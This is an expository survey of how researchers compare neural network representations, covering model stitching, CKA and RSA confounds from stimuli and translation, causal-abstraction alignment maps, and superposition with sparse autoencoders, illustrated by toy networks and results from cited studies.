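Task-loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Direct matching never makes this error, and every stitching layer had started from the direct-matching solution, so training on the task must have caused it. Balogh and Jelasity argue that this training produces activations that lie outside the receiver's normal range but still lead to the right label, like (2, 0) in the toy example.

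Direct matching did much better on the ResNets when they scored it by distance instead of accuracy, which also fits the toy example. But it isn't a general solution. There are twelve transformer layers to choose from, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time, and no measure did well on the transformer copies. (The low Procrustes figures may partly reflect scale, since the distance they used was not normalised.)

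### Stitching colours, birdsong and noise

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained networks to use different information from images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One network learned from images in which only the shape of the digit predicted the label, and another from images in which only the colour did. They then stitched the colour network into the shape network, using images in which both shape and colour predicted the label. At all five places where they cut the networks, the joined network was more accurate than the shape network on its own.

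This is not conclusive, because the colour network also received the digits, and their shapes may have passed through its layers unused and reached the stitching layer. Smith and colleagues therefore trained a sender on plain patches of colour and a receiver on grey digits. They used only the patches to train and test the stitching layer, so the input contained no information about digit shapes. The receiver was 99.0% accurate on digits, and the joined network was 100% accurate on colours at every cut.

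Finally, they tried it without a sender. They drew one random vector for each of the ten classes, added noise to make thousands of variants, and fed these to the stitching layer in place of activations. This worked too. They repeated the exercise with larger networks trained on ImageNet, on birdsong recordings turned into images, and on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which local texture does not predict the label. The table shows the joined network's accuracy in per cent for four of the six cuts.

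| Sender and receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the final layer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| Ten ImageNet classes into birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Random clusters into ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

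The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the top row, where it is the Stylized network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images.

From block 3 onwards, random clusters made a better sender than any of the trained networks. At the last cut, this is because the layer has 2,048 units and there are only 1,000 cluster centres. The centres are therefore almost certainly linearly independent, so an affine map can send each one to a point that the final layer assigns to the right class. Smith and colleagues likewise think their stitches worked mainly because the senders' classes formed well-separated clusters, and accuracy fell when they made the random clusters noisier. They could even stitch a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8, and this worked especially well at the later layers.

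A task-trained stitching layer and the frozen layers after it thus amount to a probe on the sender. Success shows that this probe can separate the classes using the sender's activations, but not that the receiver separates them by the same features. It is less clear how often this misleads people in practice. In the experiments that rule out leaked information, the stitching layer learns a task that the receiver never learned, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge departs from normal use.

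Failure is hard to interpret as well. Stitching Stylized into ImageNet failed at every cut, but a longer search might have found a better map, or the sender's classes may have been less distinct. One useful control, from *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025), is to stitch from a network with random weights. The resulting accuracy gives an idea of how much the stitching layer has learned by itself.

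### Stricter ways to fit the stitch

Direct matching would give random clusters a low score because they look nothing like the receiver's activations. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, agree that task-loss matching can be too permissive, but consider direct matching too strict because it also penalises mismatches that don't affect later layers. If the layers after A use only the first unit, stitching in a sender that lacks the second unit would halve R² but leave the output unchanged. As a compromise, they fit the stitching layer so that activations match at the cut and at every later hidden layer.

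They also change the training images. For each real image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's activations almost match those for the real image. They fit the stitching layer on these synthetic images, with the receiver's responses to them as the target, and test it on real ones. Suppose the sender responds only to colour. A synthetic image may then have the right colour but no recognisable digit, and a receiver that relies on shape will respond to it differently, so the stitching layer learns a translation that fails on real digits. If both networks are insensitive to the same features, training on synthetic images does little harm.

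Athanasiadis and colleagues report that this method distinguishes networks that rely on different cues, which ordinary stitching does not. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes to their inputs also appear less similar to ordinary networks under this method than earlier stitching studies had suggested. They judge the method partly by whether its results agree with intuition. This test is reasonable when the experimenter has controlled the cues, but much weaker for the comparison of robust and ordinary networks, because nobody knows the right answer there.

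### How much flexibility adds

Direct matching still leaves open which maps to allow. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, measured the effect of this choice on artificial data. They generated pairs of 64-dimensional representations with a known shared correlation and fitted four kinds of map on 50,000 points. On separate test points, they took the step from one input to another in each representation and computed the cosine between the two steps. These are the averages over ten runs for five of the nine correlations they tried:

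| True shared correlation | Rotation or reflection | With one overall scale | With a scale per dimension | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.131 | 0.151 |
| 0.3 | 0.295 | 0.295 | 0.361 | 0.399 |
| 0.5 | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.553 | 0.588 |
| 0.7 | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.728 | 0.748 |
| 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.907 |

On average over all nine cases, the score was 0.004 too low with a rotation, 0.038 too high with a scale per dimension, and 0.063 too high with an unrestricted linear map. The excess matters most when the networks share little. At a true correlation of 0.1, the linear map raises the score by half.

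A more likely explanation than overfitting is that some dimensions match better than others. There were far more training points than coefficients, and the scores come from new points, so overfitting can't be the main reason. Suppose two representations have two dimensions each, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.1. A rotation has to keep both dimensions at full size, so it scores about the average, 0.5. Least squares shrinks each dimension in proportion to its correlation, so the well-matched one dominates, and the cosine rises to about √((0.81 + 0.01)/2) = 0.64. Testing on new inputs doesn't remove this gain, because the well-matched dimension is easier to predict there too. The 0.64 correctly describes how well the best linear map predicts the direction of a step, but it overstates how much the two representations share on average.

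How strict a comparison by rotation is depends on the steps before it. In their comparisons of real models, Shang and colleagues reduce each representation to its main principal components and rescale these to equal variance before rotating, which would turn B into A. After this rescaling, the best rotation gives an average agreement close to the mean canonical correlation, so the whole procedure is about as permissive as SVCCA, even though its last step is only a rotation.

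### When any map is allowed

Researchers could try to make flexible maps safe by using a harder test. Causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, requires the outputs to be correct and to change in the right way when a researcher alters the activations.

One possible algorithm for the alarm on network A stores whether the first unit is on, then checks whether both units are on. To test it, we run input 2, which gives (0, 1), and replace the first activation with its value for input 3. The activations become (1, 1) and the alarm sounds. The algorithm gives the same result when we swap its stored value in the same way. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network produces the algorithm's answer. In a real network, a stored value may be spread over many units, so researchers first apply an invertible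 alignment map to the layer, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and then apply the inverse map.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map may be any invertible function, there is always one that gives perfect agreement. They assume that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are;
- every layer gives different inputs different activations;
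- at every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

They also limit the swaps to values that can arise from actual inputs, including through earlier swaps. Under these assumptions, the network and the algorithm must give the same outputs on ordinary inputs, so the theorem covers every algorithm for the task that the network solves. The paper describes the result as mapping any network to any algorithm, which is slightly too broad.

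The assumptions suggest how this is possible. No two inputs share an activation, so the map can treat each input separately. A swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces, and the map back can send that combination to any activation that yields the required answer. This is the (2, 0) trick with a lookup table instead of an affine map. The mathematician Max Newman raised a similar objection to purely structural descriptions of the world in 1928. If the maps are unrestricted, finding the same algorithm in two networks is uninformative, because each network would also match every other algorithm for the task.

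The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely give different inputs different activations, if numbers have unlimited precision. But some networks can't produce every output, because their last hidden layer is too narrow for the number of outputs.

Their experiments show that training can find such maps. In one task, a small network receives four vectors and must output whether the first two match each other exactly when the last two do. With rotations as the maps, algorithms that first work out whether a pair is equal fitted the early layers much better than the third, which would normally suggest where the network stores the intermediate answers. With a reversible neural network as the map, the fit was nearly perfect at every layer. The fit exceeded 80% even for a network with random weights. But an algorithm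 that first copies one of the vectors stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect one exists. Sutter and colleagues think their neural map was too small to express it.

They also tested Pythia models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm stores the order in which the names appear. Neural maps reached 100% agreement with the algorithm in models with random weights, and lower agreement in the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. In the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. When the map was a rotation,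 agreement rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

This last result is a reason to prefer linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues lean towards that reading, but they can't justify it formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers faced the same trade-off with probes and never agreed on how to settle it.

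A better reply is that the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that it will work on inputs that weren't used to choose it. The learned maps worked on new sentences containing familiar names, but agreement was low when Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names and tested on another. A test on new inputs can therefore expose a map that has memorised its examples, but only if the new inputs differ from the old ones in the right respect, which in this case was the names.

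## The inputs: how the choice of stimuli and wording changes the verdict

Similarity scores, like the learned maps of Sutter and colleagues, depend on the inputs. Researchers calculate each score from a finite list of inputs, so a difference between two networks can affect the score only if some of those inputs reveal it.

### When two features coincide

Suppose the inputs to toy network A are coloured shapes. Its first unit is on for squares and off for circles, and its second is on for red and off for blue. Inputs 1 to 4 are then a blue circle, a red circle, a blue square and a red square. We can treat each unit as a separate network, one responding only to shape and the other only to colour.

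If the test set contains only blue circles and red squares, the two networks have identical activation matrices, and no measure can tell them apart. On all four inputs, their linear CKA is 0. For networks with one unit each, CKA is the squared correlation between the units, so the cases in between are easy to work out. With equal numbers of circles and squares, and of red and blue objects, they are:

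| Blue circles and red squares as a share of the test set | Correlation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Even if one object in twenty breaks the pattern, the score is still 0.81. Adding more inputs from the same source doesn't lower it.

With many categories, a coincidental match requires more, because the distances between categories have to match as well. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one system that registers how shiny objects are and another that registers their shape. Glossy balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, and dogs differ from light bulbs in both, so the two systems can have nearly the same geometry without sharing a feature.

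Their simplest simulation uses 100 points in two clusters on a plane. In one system, the similarity of two points depends on the distance between them, and in the other on the angle between them as seen from the origin. When the clusters are centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), they are far apart and lie in different directions, and the two systems' similarity tables correlate strongly. When the centres are moved to (1, 1) and (8, 8), with both systems unchanged, the clusters are still far apart but lie in the same direction, and the correlation is low.

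Dujmović and colleagues then turned to real images. They trained one VGG-16, a convolutional network, on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. For other copies, they added a single pixel to each photograph, in a position that indicated its category. These copies learned to rely entirely on the pixel. They classified images perfectly when it was present and were close to chance when it was absent, whereas the ordinary network did equally well either way.

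In one condition, the distances between the ten pixel positions had a correlation above 0.9 with the distances between the ten categories in the ordinary network. On test images that included the pixel, the RSA score between the pixel network and the ordinary network was about as high as between two ordinary networks. Having learned the same ten categories does not by itself explain the high score, because two other groups of pixel networks learned them just as well and scored much lower. Their pixel layouts were unrelated or opposite to the ordinary network's geometry. On test images without the pixel, all the scores were low.

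The same method worked with brain recordings. Dujmović and colleagues took 3,200 images that other researchers had shown to macaques and placed a small white patch in each, according to the distances between the categories' representations in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Networks that used only the patch matched the monkeys' geometry as well as networks trained on natural images did.

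In these experiments, the researchers fitted the positions to the geometry they wanted to imitate, and such a match is unlikely to arise by accident. Their last experiment is more worrying because they did no such fitting. They used a well-known set of images of faces, bodies and objects, and placed the pixels for animate things near one another, those for faces near one another, and so on. Networks that relied on these pixels correlated with human brain responses as well as ordinary networks did. When the positions were random, the correlation was significantly lower. Any feature that follows the same hierarchy of categories, such as colour or texture, could have this effect.

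Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown such features explain any published result. The scores also describe the geometry correctly. Someone who thinks, as Churchland did, that meaning lies in the distances could accept that the pixel network and the ordinary network represent the images alike. But they would then have to say that the likeness disappears when one pixel is removed from each image.

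### Similarity inherited from the images

Two networks can also score as similar because both preserve some of the similarities among their inputs. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in an early layer, even if the weights are random. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, compared the first layers of two ResNet-18 networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise, and got a CKA of 0.99. They got only 0.95 for a network trained on ImageNet and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10.

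Their correction starts from the table of inner products between inputs that CKA uses:

1. Compute the table K for each network, and a table K⁰ from the raw pixels in the same way.
2. Find the number α that makes K − αK⁰ as small as possible.
3. Compare what is left of the two networks' tables.

Suppose each network's table is K⁰ plus a deviation one tenth as large, and the deviations are unrelated to K⁰ and to each other. The cosine between the tables is 1/1.01, or 0.99, but it drops to 0 after K⁰ is subtracted from each. In the real comparison, the subtraction lowered the random networks' score from 0.99 to 0.43 and the trained pair's from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair now scores higher. The remaining 0.43 may come from the random networks' shared architecture, or from effects of the pixels that subtracting a single multiple of K⁰ doesn't remove.

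Cui and colleagues also tested whether the correction helps identify related networks. They compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many of the 50 scores were significantly higher than those between random networks. They made the random networks by either adding strong noise to the weights or shuffling them. The table gives the percentage of trained pairs identified, first against the noisy networks and then against the shuffled ones.

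| Block of the network | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| 2 | 94, 100 | 100, 100 |
| 3 | 0, 100 | 100, 100 |
| 4 | 0, 28 | 100, 100 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| 6 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

The correction helps considerably in blocks 3 and 4 but hardly at all deeper in the network, perhaps because networks trained on different categories really do differ there.

Subtracting K⁰ can discard something that two trained networks share, such as a part of the pixel layout that both preserve because it is useful. The researcher also has to decide how to measure the similarity of the raw inputs, which is harder for sentences than for pixels. The correction wouldn't help much against the planted pixel, because one pixel hardly affects the inner product of two whole images. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that completely removes confounds that the experimenter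 hasn't identified.

### Equivalent networks that score as different

The inputs can also make equivalent networks look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) begins with a network of four neurons that encodes a direction, like the angle of a clock hand. The neurons' preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's preferred direction, or zero if that cosine is negative.

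Suppose the preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the test inputs point in the same four directions. Each input then activates one neuron, and the responses to any two different inputs have an inner product of 0. If we turn all the preferred directions by 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons at 0.71 and shares one of them with each neighbouring input, so the responses to neighbouring inputs have an inner product of 0.5.

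The two versions are equally useful. A linear readout can recover the direction exactly from either, provided its weights are adjusted for the turn. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove more generally that if inputs are spread evenly over all directions and the task treats every direction alike, any readout from one version has a counterpart for the other with the same average error. This remains true under the usual models of noise in neurons. The turn can matter when the task gives north a special role.

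Even so, linear CKA between the two versions is only 0.82 on the four test inputs, compared with 0.94 on every direction on the circle. The four inputs exaggerate the difference because they happen to line up with the neurons of one version. CKA ignores rotations of the activation space, but turning the neurons' preferred directions doesn't rotate that space, because each neuron cuts off at zero.

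More neurons reduce the problem. If n is a multiple of four and each neuron responds to half the circle, the normalised inner product of two inputs 90 degrees apart varies with the turn by (2/n) tan(π/n). This variation is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But training can undo the benefit. In one simulation, fifteen neurons gradually lined up along four directions, and in others a penalty on activity left only four of the fifteen active.

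Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. The neurons again spread out over the angles, with a random offset in each network. The further apart two networks' offsets were, the lower their CKA, with a correlation of −0.91. The offset had no clear relation to how well a network reproduced the images (r = 0.03).

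Davari and colleagues had to train networks specially to change CKA without changing accuracy, whereas here different starting weights were enough. However, the images came from a single rotated character, and photographs rarely have such an exact symmetry because most have a right way up. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that the similarity tables of three standard image models also changed as they rotated the inputs, but they don't claim that those models' representations at different angles are equivalent. The correction by Cui and colleagues can't in general remove the effect. Someone designing a measure to ignore the symmetry would first need to identify it.

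### Whether rankings persist across datasets

A ranking of model pairs by similarity on one dataset may not hold on another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* tested this with 64 image models and 23 datasets, ranging from everyday photographs to textures and medical scans. It calculated linear CKA for every pair of models, giving 2,016 scores per dataset, and then correlated these scores between every pair of datasets.

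The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, which is high enough for broad patterns to persist. But if the scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.756 means that, for two randomly chosen pairs of models, the pair that is more alike on one dataset is less alike on another about 23% of the time. Scores were most stable for pairs with very high or very low average similarity and varied most for those in the middle.

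How the models had learned mattered more than their architecture or size. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, were the most consistent. Comparisons between models trained on labelled categories and models trained on images with captions were the least consistent. Labels and captions may tie a model to particular categories, so that it behaves differently on images that don't contain those categories. The evidence for this is indirect because the training data differed along with the training method, and only the models trained with captions had seen the largest collections.

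The dataset also affected whether models with similar representations had similar accuracy. On datasets of one kind of thing, such as flowers, they did, and no two accurate models had very dissimilar representations. On ImageNet the relation was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. The claim that accurate models come to resemble one another could therefore hold on flowers but fail on ImageNet, even with the same models and the same measure.

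### Choosing inputs on purpose

The most direct remedy for a coincidence in the stimuli is to add examples that break it, such as red circles and blue squares in the toy case. Dujmović and colleagues recommend controlled experiments of this kind, along with more varied datasets. But researchers must first suspect a particular feature, because a photograph has far too many features to vary them all.

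Another approach uses the models themselves to find inputs that reveal their differences. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposed starting from an image of random noise and gradually changing it until two image classifiers label it differently. Nobody needs to know the correct label in advance, because at least one classifier must be wrong.

*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) extends this from labels to distances. It tests which of six networks best predicts how different two faces look to people. All six had the VGG-16 architecture. One had learned to classify objects, two to identify faces, two to compress and reconstruct faces, and one to recover the settings of the graphics program that had drawn a face (inverse rendering). In each pair, one network had learned from photographs and the other from computer-drawn faces.

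To choose the faces, they treated each of the six networks in turn as the true model of human judgement. They measured how much better a second copy of that network predicted its distances than the best rival did, then adjusted the faces to increase this advantage across all six. Ninety people judged the faces, thirty for each of three sets. No network predicted their judgements significantly better than all the others on randomly drawn faces or on faces chosen to cover a wide range of differences. On the controversial faces, the inverse-rendering network predicted them better than the other five did.

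Golan and colleagues pointed out that this network had an advantage because it had learned from faces drawn by the same graphics program as the test faces. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with 864 participants, shows that the source of the faces matters. On random computer-drawn faces seen from the front, no two of the six networks differed significantly. On controversial faces, the identification and reconstruction networks trained on drawn faces did worse than the other four.

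The next experiment used drawn faces seen from different angles. All six pairs in a trial used the same two viewpoints, so that differences in angle couldn't decide which pair looked most different. On random drawn faces, four of the other five networks beat the network trained to identify people in photographs, but on random photorealistic faces it beat all five. Neither result depended on searching for faces on which the networks disagreed. A researcher would have ranked this network near the bottom using only the drawn faces and at the top using only the photorealistic ones.

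A search for controversial inputs, on which two networks disagree, will find some for almost any pair, so finding them is little evidence of how alike the networks are on ordinary inputs. Golan and colleagues therefore use scores on controversial faces to rank models, not to measure how good each one is. A thorough search that found no disagreement would be more informative, because it would be much harder to explain as a lucky choice of inputs.

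### Captions and prompts

To compare an image model with a language model, researchers usually give the image model a picture and the language model its caption. The two models' activations then come from different inputs, and the similarity score depends on how much of the picture the caption describes. Huh, Cheung and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024, shortened detailed image descriptions to several lengths and found that language models and image models agreed more when the captions were longer.

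A short caption could limit the score however good the language model is. Suppose a test set has 50 pictures in each category, and every caption only names the category. Any language model then gives all 50 the same activations and has no basis for choosing among the other 49 as neighbours. If it picks ten of these at random, and the image model's ten are in the same category, the two models will share 10/49 of their neighbours on average, an mKNN of about 0.20.

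A language model can also add the missing detail itself. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to Qwen3 models, trained only on text, and let them continue writing. They averaged the activations over the continuation and over all layers, then used mKNN to compare the result with DINOv2, trained only on images, and BEATs, trained only on sounds. Writing 128 tokens (words or parts of words) was enough to increase the agreement with both.

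Asking the model to imagine seeing what the caption described further increased its agreement with DINOv2 and reduced its agreement with BEATs. Asking it to imagine hearing the scene had the opposite effect. When the model processed the prompt and caption without generating any text, these instructions lowered the agreement.

One caption described nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Without an instruction to see, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a Korean–Chinese cultural centre. With the instruction, it wrote about rice, egg and toppings, and the neighbours were other foods, as they were for the image model. In another case, the instruction reduced agreement with the image model. When asked to picture a map of Suess, a place on Mars, the model generated speculation about Narnia and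 Dr. Seuss.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from visual words alone. Adding ten random visual words to each caption lowered the agreement, and replacing the caption with them lowered it further, so the words have to suit the scene. When the continuations were rewritten without sensory language, agreement with both models fell. Rewriting a visual continuation as an auditory one shifted agreement towards the sound model. Longer continuations helped up to 256 tokens, but agreement could decline again at 512, apparently because the text drifted off the subject.

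They conclude that a model's representation isn't fixed by training and that a prompt can steer it. The experiments also fit a simpler description, in which the prompt gets the model to write a better caption, which then becomes the input to the comparison. Since the agreement changed whenever they edited the text, much of the effect must depend on the text's content. But the extra detail came from the model. Nobody told it what goes on top of nasi goreng, so the higher score is evidence that it had learned something about how the dish looks that the original caption hadn't brought out.

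Telling a Qwen3 model to imagine seeing the scene modestly improved its answers to yes-or-no questions about pictures when it was given only captions. Its overall score on 2,334 questions rose from 64.78 to 67.14.

### The same sentence in two languages

Translation changes a sentence's wording while roughly keeping its meaning. Researchers test whether a multilingual model represents languages alike by running sentences and their translations through it and collecting each language's activations in a separate matrix.

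The best-known early results seemed to conflict. In *BERT is Not an Interlingua*, Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019) applied PWCCA to a version of the language model BERT trained on about a hundred languages and found that it separated the languages, more so in its deeper layers. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Conneau, Wu and colleagues (2020) used CKA and found similar structure across languages, even between models each trained on only one.

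Del and Fishel re-examined the earlier result in 2021 and attributed it to how the researchers had represented each sentence. A network produces one list of activations per token, and these lists have to be reduced to a single row per sentence, for example by averaging them or by keeping only one. When Del and Fishel made a different choice at this step, they found that the languages converged, and they got the same pattern with four similarity measures. The difference between PWCCA and CKA therefore doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

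In 2022, Del and Fishel argued that CCA and CKA are poorly suited to the question. Much of the interest in multilingual models comes from being able to train a classifier on English and use it unchanged on other languages. For that to work, the activations for the two languages have to agree without being rotated or shifted first. Both languages pass through the same network, so unit 7 is the same unit for both, and they correlated each unit's activations for one language with its activations for the translations. This is close to the strict unit-by-unit comparison that makes no sense for separately trained networks. It also showed the languages first coming together in the middle layers.

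A model can share structure across languages and still keep the languages apart. Suppose toy network A's four inputs are English sentences, and translating any of them into French adds 1 to the first unit's activation. CKA between the languages is 1.00 because centring removes the shift, and each unit's activations correlate perfectly across the languages. But the French activations are (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (2, 1), so the engineer's alarm, with its threshold of 1.5, gives false alarms for inputs 2 and 3.

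## The units of description: neurons, directions, dictionary features and named concepts

Del and Fishel's unit-by-unit comparison doesn't carry over to separately trained networks. To compare those, a researcher must either match each unit in one network with a unit in the other or describe the activations using something other than individual units.

Toy network A has one unit for shape and one for colour. After a 45-degree rotation, each unit mixes the two, so no unit in the original has a counterpart in the rotated version. The two versions match again if the researcher can use any direction, meaning any weighted sum of units, because both have a direction for shape and another for colour. But they also have infinitely many other directions, and this description doesn't identify which two matter. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find the useful directions automatically. It learns a large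 dictionary of directions and rewrites each input's activations as a sum of a few entries. A researcher can also start from named concepts, such as "square", and look for each one in both networks.

### Three features in two units

Network A has one unit per feature, but many researchers suspect that real networks represent far more features than they have units, which is called superposition. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the equation y = Az, where z lists the strengths of n features, y lists the activations of m units, and m is smaller than n. Each column of the matrix A is the direction in which one feature moves the activations.

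Suppose networks P and Q each have two units and represent dogs, cars and trees:

| Picture | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Dog | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Car | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Tree | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

P stores cars and trees at opposite ends of its second unit, while Q stores dogs and trees at opposite ends of its first. Either network's activations distinguish the four pictures. But if a picture contains both a car and a tree, the two cancel out in P, and its activations are the same as for a blank picture. Q has the same problem with a dog and a tree. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together.

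RSA compares distances, which depend on the packing. In P the car and the tree are farthest apart, at a distance of 2, while the other two pairs are at 1.41. In Q the dog and the tree are farthest apart. The two lists of distances between the three objects have a correlation of −0.50, although both networks represent the same three features. Adding the blank picture raises the correlation to 0.56.

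Liu and colleagues derive a general formula. Let G = AᵀA be the table of inner products between a network's feature directions, which records how much each pair of features overlaps. If the features are uncorrelated, vary equally and average zero, and there are many inputs, then RSA (computed on inner products) and linear CKA both approach

Tr(G_P G_Q) / (‖G_P‖ · ‖G_Q‖)

In the example, both tables have ones on the diagonal. P's table also has −1 in the two entries for car and tree, and Q's has −1 in the two for dog and tree. The numerator is 3 and each squared size is 5, so the score is 3/5, or 0.60. The formula depends only on how each network packs its features, so it gives the same score whatever the features are.

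The score drops much further when many features share a layer. If two networks pack the same n features into m units in independent random directions, with normally distributed weights, the expected score is about m/(m + n + 1). With 1,000 features and 100 units, that is 0.09. A later layer could still recover the features if few are active at once. The number of units this requires grows in proportion to k ln(n/k), where k is the number of active features, according to a result from compressed sensing.

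Packing can also reverse a ranking, so that the pair of networks sharing fewer features gets the higher score. Suppose two other networks have 500 units and 1,000 features each, but share only half of those features. Extending the calculation to them gives about 0.17, nearly twice the score of the pair with identical features and 100 units. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in simulations.

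They don't conclude that RSA and CKA are flawed, since these measures correctly describe the activations. Packing does matter for some uses. For example, an alarm that detects trees by a negative second unit in P would never go off in Q. But the raw score can be badly misleading about which features two networks share. How often it misleads depends on how differently real networks pack their features, and independent random directions are the worst case. Networks with similar architectures and training data may well pack their features in similar ways.

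### Matching neurons one by one

The strictest useful comparison of two networks pairs up their neurons. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) uses a soft-matching score, the average correlation between paired units under the best possible pairing. If one layer is wider than the other, the pairing may split a unit's weight among several partners.

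In P and Q, if the three features are independent and equally variable, the best pairing matches units with the same number. P's first unit responds only to dogs, while Q's responds positively to dogs and negatively to trees, so their correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The second units have the same correlation. More generally, if one network gives each feature its own unit and the other mixes n features equally in each unit, the correlations fall to 1/√n.

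Longon and colleagues tested whether training produces different packings by training pairs of small networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units. Each feature was active 10% of the time, and the two networks in a pair differed only in their random starting weights. Almost no neuron had a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5 when they compared how the networks distributed the features both had learned. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and matched dictionary entries instead of neurons. The matching score rose sharply for networks with 16 and 32 units, and approached 1 for the largest. It fell for networks with 8 units, perhaps because those had learned fewer features in common.

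The results for full-sized networks were mixed. Longon and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s, and two vision transformers, trained on ImageNet from different starting weights. Matching dictionary entries instead of neurons raised the score at both transformer layers and at the deeper ResNet layer, but lowered it at the middle ResNet layer. Longon and colleagues suggest that middle layers hold simpler, less entangled features, so the autoencoder's errors lower the score more than separating the features raises it.

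Linear regression was less affected by packing, because a linear map can mix features back together. One network's neurons were generally easier to predict from the other network's dictionary entries than from the other network's neurons. Predicting dictionary entries from dictionary entries usually worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons, probably because the errors of the two autoencoders add up. Using dictionary entries instead of neurons improved predictions of visual cortex responses in one person's brain scans by 13.9% for the ResNet and 3.5% for the transformer. Scans of three other people gave similar results.

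Nobody knows the true features of these large networks, so the gains are indirect evidence of superposition. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder might construct new representations instead of untangling existing ones. The same doubt applies to a test by Liu and colleagues on the image models DINO and CLIP. For most layers and pairs of models, one model's dictionary entries predicted the other's activations better than its raw activations did. But Liu and colleagues trained the dictionaries on both models together, rewarded each model's entries for reconstructing the other's activations, and used twice as many dictionary entries as the layer had units. Such a dictionary might well predict better than raw activations even without superposition.

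Neurons may also be less arbitrary than the superposition argument implies. Longon and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found "privileged axes", neurons with similar responses in separately trained networks or in different brains. Randomly rotating the axes would destroy these matches, so where they occur, individual neurons are meaningful units of comparison.

### Two dictionaries for one network

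A sparse autoencoder turns a vector of activations x into a longer list of strengths f(x), most of which are zero, and uses them to reconstruct x:

x̂ = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ + b

Each dⱼ is a dictionary entry, a direction in activation space, and b is a constant. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping f(x) sparse, either by adding a penalty on the strengths or by keeping only the k largest (a TopK autoencoder). For network P, the ideal dictionary has the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and for Q it has (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). With these dictionaries, a dog, a car and a tree each activate one entry in P and the corresponding entry in Q, so the two descriptions match perfectly.

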